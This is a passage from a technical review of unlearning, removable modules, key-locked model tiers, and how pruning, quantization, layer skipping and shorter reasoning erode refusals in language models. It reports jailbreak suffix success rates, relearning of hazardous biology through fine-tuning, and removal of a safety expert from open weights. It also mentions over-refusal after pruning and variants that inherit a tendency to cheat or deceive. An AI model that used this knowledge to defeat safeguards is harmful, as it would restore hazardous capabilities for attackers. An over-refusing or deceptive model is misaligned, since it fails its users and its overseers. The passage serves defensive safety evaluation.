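The deletion also weakened Intern-S2 on harmless biology. On the ten MMLU subjects closest to the hazard, mostly biology and health, the model scored 68.2% after the deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. On all other subjects, it scored 83.2% with the deletion and 84.2% without it.

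To test durability, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned REX and models treated with nine unlearning methods on 250 million tokens of instructions with the life-science material removed. The table shows WMDP biology scores before and after this training. The middle column comes from a version fine-tuned without putting the copies back.

| Model | REX, copies present during fine-tuning | REX, copies deleted beforehand | RMU alone |
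|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 32.4% → 42.8% | 32.4% → 63.0% | 44.1% → 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6% → 55.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 37.4% → 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 33.6% → 41.3% | 33.6% → 55.7% | 29.2% → 60.8% |

With the copies in place, REX had the lowest score after fine-tuning in every test, including the cybersecurity tests. The router sends biology-related text to the copies, so they absorb most of what the model relearns, and the developer then deletes them. A company can therefore do its own instruction training without bringing back most of the hazardous knowledge.

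Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so the middle column is the better guide to what would happen after release. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the scores almost exactly to their pre-RMU levels of 62.9% and 64.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step but not the deletion. On Gemma, REX ended only five points below RMU alone. None of these tests trained the model on hazardous text, though an attacker probably would.

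Approved users would get the fine-tuned version with the copies still in place. For Qwen3.5, this version scored 81.7% on the biology test, compared with 84.0% for the original model after the same instruction training. Across the three models and two domains, the gap ranged from 2.3 to 6.0 points.

### Letting domains group themselves

All of these methods need someone to label hazardous text. EMO, the mixture-of-experts model whose experts group themselves by topic, needs no labels, because it assumes that the words in one document usually concern the same subject. Wang and colleagues therefore made all the tokens in a document choose from a shared pool of experts. With $p_t$ for the router's probabilities on token $t$ and $T$ for the number of tokens in the document, the pool is

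$$\mathcal{D} = \text{top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right),$$

which means the $d$ experts with the highest average probability. Each token then uses eight experts from the pool. The size $d$ varies at random from document to document, so that the trained model works with many different numbers of experts.

Training a mixture-of-experts model normally includes a loss that spreads the work evenly over the experts. Calculating this loss over only a few documents at a time pushes the model to use many experts for each document, which works against the grouping. Wang and colleagues calculated it over many documents at once, so the model could use different experts for different documents while keeping each document to its own pool.

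EMO's advantage over an ordinary model, mentioned earlier, grows when fewer of the experts relevant to a subject remain:

| Experts kept | Loss, EMO | Loss, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

One worked example from the subject was enough to choose the experts. This flexibility made the full model slightly worse on some tests. It scored 12.0% on GSM8K, compared with 13.9% for the ordinary model, and averaged nearly two points lower on tests with written answers. On MMLU it scored slightly higher, at 42.8% compared with 42.4%.

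EMO works well when a developer keeps only one subject's experts, but Wang and colleagues didn't test deleting one subject's experts and keeping the rest. The training doesn't stop experts outside the biology group from learning some biology. The groups also form around broad topics such as health or mathematics, so a developer can't choose to store virology separately from medicine. EMO's possible advantage over labelled methods is that a developer could try to remove a subject that nobody considered hazardous during training.

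### A key that unlocks the stronger tier

With every method so far, a developer who wants to publish a safe version has to withhold part of the weights. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) propose a Tiered Language Model, whose weights are all published but arranged to give only the weaker model. A secret key describes how to rearrange about 5% of the weights to get the extra capabilities.

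The key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges two attention heads or two neurons from different layers. The swaps change the positions of the weights but not their values. They would ruin an ordinary model, so the model has to learn during its original training to work in both arrangements.

In that stage, both arrangements train on the same public text. The weights that the key moves learn only from the rearranged model, while all the other weights learn from both. The public model can't adjust the movable weights to suit itself, so it learns to rely mainly on the others. Next, the developer teaches the rearranged model the private material by changing only the movable weights. This stage minimizes

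$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{private}} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{now}}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{private}}$ is the rearranged model's prediction error on the private material, and the other term measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted from what they were before this stage. A larger $\beta$ holds the public model more firmly in place.

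El Feghali and colleagues tested three kinds of private capability:

- They trained the rearranged version of a 650-million-weight model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. Its Spanish improved steadily, while the public version's Spanish didn't improve and its English didn't get worse.
- They taught the same model to follow instructions. The rearranged version's win rate, as judged by another language model, rose from about 50% to over 85%. The public version's fell to about 15%, roughly what they expected from a model without instruction training.
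- They had a 180-million-weight model memorize 400 invented biographies. The rearranged version recalled all of them perfectly, and the public version recalled none.

Training both arrangements at every step would roughly double the computation. Training the rearranged version only once every 20 steps worked nearly as well and added about 5% to the computation. The public version also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same performance. For the smaller model, the key takes up about 6 kilobytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for a LoRA adapter that performs about as well.

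The design also allows several levels of access. In one experiment, the first key unlocked German, the second added Turkish, and the third added Spanish. The public version's performance hardly changed.

The hidden biographies were hard to recover in El Feghali and colleagues' tests. Training the public version on some of the biographies didn't reveal the others, and an incomplete key was of little use. The published weights contain statistical traces of which parts the key moves, though these didn't reveal the key itself. But the biographies are unrelated facts, so knowing some doesn't help with the rest. The knowledge in a capability like Spanish or virology is more connected, and these tests don't show whether it would be as hard to recover.

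El Feghali and colleagues don't offer a mathematical proof of security and warn that a determined attacker could try methods they haven't tested. Their largest model has 650 million weights, too few to learn a truly hazardous capability, so it isn't clear whether the separation would hold in a much larger model.

The design also protects only what the developer teaches in the private stage. Both versions learn from the public text, so any virology in that text would be available without the key. A developer would have to filter out the virology before training and would face the problem with mislabelled documents that SGTM and GRAM reduce.

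### Choosing between the designs

| Method | Preparation | What approved users get | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | During the original training, with about 6% more computation | The model before deletion | Possible after deletion; as hard to reverse as strict filtering in one small model |
| GRAM | During the original training, with about the usual computation | Any combination of modules | Possible after deletion; resisted a small amount of fine-tuning |
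| REX | After training, with 273 million tokens plus RMU for biology in Qwen3.5 | A model slightly weaker than the original | Possible after deletion; ordinary fine-tuning brings back part of the capability |
| EMO | During the original training, without labels | The model with all its experts | Possible with some experts deleted; nobody has tested this on hazardous skills |
| Tiered Language Models | During the original training, with about 5% more computation, then private training | The published weights and a key | Possible with all the weights; no proof of security |

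REX is the only one of these methods that a company can apply to a model it has already trained, and only if the model has experts. A company planning its next model could use SGTM or GRAM, which remove a capability more thoroughly. In their tests, the removal was about as hard to reverse as filtering, though neither method has been tested on a model that went through instruction training, which might mix the capability back into the rest of the model. Adding a removable part costs little compared with the original training run, so the main obstacle is that the company must decide before the run which capabilities to separate.

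Anyone who publishes a Tiered Language Model relies on its key staying secret for as long as copies of the model exist. A single leaked key would unlock every copy, and the developer couldn't revoke it. Attackers could also keep looking for the key, because the weights they downloaded contain the private material. If the developer instead deletes a module before publishing, the published weights don't contain the part that held most of the capability. A key does let approved users run the stronger model on their own machines without receiving a separate set of weights.

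These designs work best for knowledge that comes from recognizable documents. Claude Opus 5 got better at finding security flaws without training on cyber tasks, presumably because it learned most of that skill from ordinary programming. A module reserved for hacking texts probably wouldn't have contained the skill.

Making parts easy to remove also creates a risk once the weights are public, because anyone can then remove them. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, then combined them with a finished model. Adding the safety expert raised the model's score on safety tests from 74.9 to 94.0 and barely changed its other abilities. If a developer published such a model, anyone who downloaded it could remove the safety expert and keep nearly all of the model's other abilities.

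## Whether the weaker version stays safe

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, by adjusting the same weights that store its knowledge. Pruning that removes knowledge can therefore remove refusals too. It can even remove refusals first, because most pruning methods keep the weights that matter most for the calibration text, and ordinary text contains few refusals. The weaker model would then use its remaining knowledge to answer some harmful requests that the full model refuses.

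The danger of misuse depends on both what a model can do and what it is willing to do. Suppose 100 people ask a model for help with something harmful. The table shows how many get useful help, assuming the model is equally likely to refuse the requests it could answer well and the ones it couldn't.

| | Refuses 95% of requests | Refuses 50% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Could answer 80% well | 4 people | 40 people |
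| Could answer 40% well | 2 people | 20 people |

Halving the model's ability halves the harm if the model still refuses as often. But if the refusal rate also falls to 50%, the weaker model helps 20 people, five times as many as the full model did. The example treats all requests as equally dangerous, so it overstates the danger of a variant that has lost only the most harmful skills. It also applies mainly to models that stay on the company's servers, since anyone with the weights can cheaply fine-tune the refusals away.

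### Refusals after pruning and quantization

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, deleted half the weights of two Llama chat models and sent each version 100 harmful requests. They also tried the requests with suffixes, text that attackers add to get past refusals. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases. The table shows the success rates.

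| Version | Llama-2-7B, plain | Llama-2-7B, suffix | Llama-3-8B, plain | Llama-3-8B, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 16% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, calibration on refusals | 17% | 13% | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, calibration on general instructions | 17% | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| Magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% | not reported | not reported |

Wanda calibrated on general instructions had little effect on how the two models handled plain requests, but it made both much more vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. Calibrating on harmful requests paired with refusals prevented much of this damage. The protection may be weaker in practice, because these requests came from the same collection as the test requests.

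To explain the damage, Chhabra and Khalili examined the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the running vector. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusals in chat models depend on this one direction. Refusals in every compressed model still depended on a single direction, but pruning had moved it. Its cosine similarity to the original was between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning, and at least 0.99 after quantization. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this difference is why earlier studies found quantized models safer than pruned ones.

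The paper's own results fit this explanation poorly. In both models, calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on general instructions did, yet it preserved more resistance to suffixes. The comparison of attack rates covers only the full and pruned models, so it doesn't show whether the quantized ones refused as often as before.

Quantization aims to keep a model's abilities, so it is a good test of whether refusals survive when abilities do. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared refusal rates and text quality across 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten combinations, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed about the same or improved. These ten included seven of the eleven versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular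 4-bit methods.

The worst case was Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points, while its answers became more similar to the reference answers by 8 points on a standard measure. A developer who tested only quality would have approved it. The refusal direction had a similarity above 0.97 to the original in every quantized model that Kadadekar examined, so a model can stop refusing even when this direction barely changes.

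Milder formats can avoid such damage. In one with about 5 bits per weight, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points. But a developer can't tell from quality scores which versions are safe. For each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures Kadadekar examined, higher quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others.

Chhabra and Khalili also tried a repair for pruned models that takes little compute and slightly strengthens the original refusal direction in one layer. It had no significant effect on five tests of ability. In the Llama-2 version pruned with general calibration data, it lowered the success rate of suffix attacks from 24% to about 14%, still above the full model's 9%. In the corresponding Llama-3 version, the rate fell only from 13% to about 11%.

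### Stable averages, different answers

A model's average score can stay nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. If compression makes 60 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right on a 1,000-question test, accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, even though more than 10% of the results changed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites two studies that found this pattern after quantization. Dutta and colleagues reported that 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. Hua and colleagues found that up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased. Overall bias scores hardly changed, but differences between demographic groups reached 18.6%.

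Rath and Maliakkal tested whether pruning has a similar effect. They used 12,148 multiple-choice questions about people who differ in age, religion or other characteristics. Each question leaves out the information needed to answer it, so the right choice is "unknown". One of the other two choices matches a stereotype. They pruned three models with Wanda, using general web text as calibration data, and asked every question five times.

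| Model | Perplexity, full | Perplexity, half the weights deleted | Stereotyped answers, full | Half deleted | 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.9 | 13.1 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4 | 4.5 | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.4 | 5.7 | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

The risk is clearest in Mistral. Pruning half its weights raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, but the pruned model chose the stereotype nearly twice as often as the full model, and its rate was well above the 33% expected from guessing. On 41% of the questions where the full model had never chosen the stereotype, the pruned model chose it at least once.

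Rath and Maliakkal argue that better pruning methods are more dangerous because they preserve fluency, which hides the damage. But at moderate pruning, the evidence for this comes from Mistral. Phi stayed about as unbiased as before when Wanda deleted half its weights, while magnitude pruning made it choose the stereotype about a third of the time and raised its perplexity far more.

The results at 70% are also hard to interpret. Gemma's 33% is what guessing would give, so the model may have lost the ability to handle the questions rather than become prejudiced. Rath and Maliakkal report new bias at this level on 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions, but they count a question if even one of five answers is stereotyped. Independent guessing would produce at least one such answer on 87% of questions.

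### Skipped layers

Skipping layers can weaken refusals even if the language model keeps all its weights. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) studied models in which an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, which the language model reads along with the text. They took the vectors from earlier encoder layers than usual and paired harmless pictures with harmful written requests. In their examples, the models refused the requests with the usual layer but answered them with an earlier one.

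LLaVA-1.5's image encoder has 24 layers. When the language model received the output of the first eight layers instead of later ones, it gave unsafe answers to 75% of the requests in one test, compared with 49% for the last eight. Using the earliest layers also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures to 25%, compared with 74% for the latest layers. So the version that was worst at interpreting pictures was also the most likely to help with something harmful, and its language model still had whatever knowledge the request needed.

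Bachu and colleagues explain that safety training had used only vectors from the usual layer, so vectors from other layers were unfamiliar to the language model. To fix this, they repeat the safety training with vectors from the intended exit layer and reward safe answers. On one set of requests left out of the training, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 50.6% to 10.5%. On two other sets, it fell less, from 65% to 38% and from 63% to 42%. Accuracy on ordinary picture questions hardly changed. The training covers only particular layers, so the developer has to include every exit layer the company might use.

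Li and Harris tested the effect of skipping layers in the language model itself. They compared Llama-3-8B with FlexiDepth, which can skip any layer in the second half of the model for a given token, and DiffSkip, which skips feed-forward parts. They also tested a version with 8 of its 32 layers removed, chosen by Block Influence, and their own method, SafeDepth. In the table, disguised requests are harmful requests worded to get past refusals.

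| Version | Unsafe answers, disguised requests | Unsafe answers, direct requests | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8.3% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 70.4% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 65.7% |
| DiffSkip | 31.3% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 63.3% |
| Eight layers deleted | 60.4% | 70.4% | 76.8% | 2.1% |
| SafeDepth | 30.2% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 66.6% |

FlexiDepth, which skips some of the model's layers, kept 93% of the full model's GSM8K score but gave five times as many unsafe answers to disguised requests. Most of this increase came from skipping layers while the model was reading the request. When Li and Harris skipped layers only during writing, the unsafe rate fell from 41.7% to 9.6%, but this also made the model refuse 27.6% of the harmless requests. Skipping layers only during reading lowered the unsafe rate just to 36.4%.

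The model often still recognized harmful requests. A simple classifier could detect them quite reliably from the running vector at layer 16, halfway through the model. For 62 of 200 harmful requests, the vector still indicated danger at layer 20, but the model answered anyway. Whether it then refuses apparently depends on later layers, and some matter much more than others. Restoring one skipped layer cut the unsafe rate from 50% to 22% on a set of test requests, while restoring another had no effect.

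SafeDepth learns which layers to skip by testing how each choice changes the safety of the complete answer. It was nearly as safe as the full model on direct requests, but gave over three times as many unsafe answers to disguised ones. It also appeared only slightly safer than DiffSkip on disguised requests. The percentages are consistent with a test of 96 requests, in which case the two methods differ by a single answer.

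The version with eight layers deleted is harder to assess. It had no repair training, solved almost no mathematics problems and got stuck in loops on 98% of the disguised requests. Many of its unsafe answers were probably useless to an attacker. It also refused most harmless requests, so the automatic judge may often have been classifying broken text rather than a choice to help or refuse.

### Shorter reasoning

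A developer can also limit a reasoning model by shortening its reasoning before it answers. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this, mostly intended to save computation. Qwen3-8B originally gave safe answers to 68.8% of 400 harmful requests. This fell to between 58% and 59% after the model was trained with L1, a method for reducing the number of tokens it uses. The share of harmful multi-step tool-use tasks it completed rose from 55.5% to about 61%. Its accuracy on knowledge questions in 29 languages also rose slightly, so a developer who tested only its abilities would have seen an improvement.

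Even a change of instructions can affect a model's safety. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to be concise, without changing its weights, its rate of safe answers fell to 63.0%. Its completion rate on harmful tool tasks also fell, from 55.5% to 52.0%, so the model became less safe on the first test but safer on the second.

Shorter reasoning doesn't have to be less safe. Zeng and colleagues also trained models with a method designed to preserve safe behaviour, which shortened their reasoning by 19.3% on reasoning tests. Qwen3-8B still lost nearly 4 points on harmful requests, but two DeepSeek models improved, one from 30.5% to 34.8% and the other from 71.5% to 82.2%.

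### Pruning that makes a model safer

Pruning can increase refusals if the developer chooses the cuts for that purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) collected a model's answers to a range of prompts and used a classifier to sort the answers into safe and unsafe. They then looked for weights that contributed much more to the unsafe answers than to the safe ones, much as Pochinkov and Schoots did with neurons and programming. They deleted a small share of the weights in the part of the network with the strongest imbalance, measured again, and repeated this until they had removed about 3% of the weights. The fastest version of the method took under eight minutes on Mistral-7B, but the table shows results for a slower, more thorough search.

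| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

Pruning Mistral-7B greatly reduced its unsafe answers and made it more resistant to jailbreaks. Four kinds of jailbreak succeeded 46% to 54% of the time before pruning and 1% to 22% afterward. But the model now refused nearly half of the harmless requests, so most customers would find it a frustrating replacement.

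Si and colleagues found that the pruned model processed harmful prompts much as before. Pruning mainly made it less likely to begin an unsafe answer and more likely to begin a refusal. The model probably still had most of the hazardous knowledge. The method therefore moves a model towards the left column of the first table rather than the bottom row, and an outsider with the weights might be able to undo the change by fine-tuning.

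Several differences help explain why this pruning strengthened refusals while other pruning weakened them. Si and colleagues used examples of both wanted and unwanted behaviour, whereas Rath and Maliakkal used web text, so Wanda was unlikely to preserve the weights that caution depends on. Si and colleagues also removed far fewer weights, and only from matrices that write to the running vector. The small size of the cuts doesn't fully explain the result, though. When Si and colleagues deleted 3% of the weights in a single uniform pass, the unsafe rate fell only to 11.2% and the quality score dropped sharply to 2.70.

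The scoring also differs. Chhabra and Khalili searched for refusal phrases, so they counted a rambling non-answer as a successful attack. The other studies of refusals mainly used language models or classifiers as judges. For one version of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar found that the refusal rates from phrase matching and from a judge differed by 65 points. None of these scores directly measures whether an attacker could use the answer.

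### Testing each variant

A developer can't infer a variant's safety from its quality scores, its size or the results of the next variant in a series. Mistral chose stereotypes more often with half its weights deleted than with 70% deleted, and in Llama-3-8B the effect of running one more layer depended on the layer. Each variant therefore needs its own safety evaluation in the form the company will run, including the number format, the exit layer and any instruction to be brief.

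The amount of testing grows quickly with the number of versions. Rath and Maliakkal collected 2,368,860 answers to measure one kind of bias in 39 versions of three models. GRAM's four modules can be combined in 16 ways, so offering each combination in three sizes would make 48 variants. Nesting and removable modules reduce the training needed for each variant, but not the testing. A company with a limited budget may do better with two or three well-tested fallbacks than a dozen it has barely examined.

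A quick screen could help decide which versions to test first. Kadadekar compared each quantized model's refusals with those of its original, looking at their length and the variety of their opening words. Of 45 quantized versions, the resulting score flagged all ten dangerous ones and rated 23 low-risk. However, Kadadekar set the thresholds on the same 45 versions, and ten cases are too few to rule out a true detection rate as low as 72%. Kadadekar recommends recalibrating the score for other models and doesn't treat a low-risk result as proof of safety.

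Before a variant could serve as an emergency fallback, the company would need to run at least these tests on both it and the full model:

- Hazardous skills, with written answers, worked examples and several attempts, because a single try can miss ability that remains. If the company plans to publish the weights, it also needs a relearning test.
- Harmful requests, both direct and disguised, in several languages, over long conversations and in tasks with tools. Kadadekar tested only single prompts in English, and Zeng and colleagues' results show that safety on requests and on tool tasks can move in opposite directions.
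- Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to catch a variant that is safe only because it refuses too much.
- Individual answers, compared with the full model's, to find new bias and factual slips such as wrong units.
- Customers' real tasks, at full length. The Llama with eight layers deleted used 3.4 times as much computation per disguised request as the full model, because it usually kept writing until it reached the length limit. A fallback like that could overload the servers during an emergency.
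- Any tendency to cheat or deceive that might cause the emergency, since a variant or a distilled student can inherit it.

People should check a sample of the automatic scores. Kadadekar's two judges agreed on 90% of answers overall but only 74% of those about truthfulness. Even when two judges agree, they can both be making the same mistake.

The company also has to decide in advance which test results are good enough. A fallback needn't match the full model on every test, but if it refuses fewer harmful requests, the company needs evidence that it has lost enough ability to make up for the difference. Classifiers outside the model can compensate for some of the lost refusals if the company has tested them together with the fallback.
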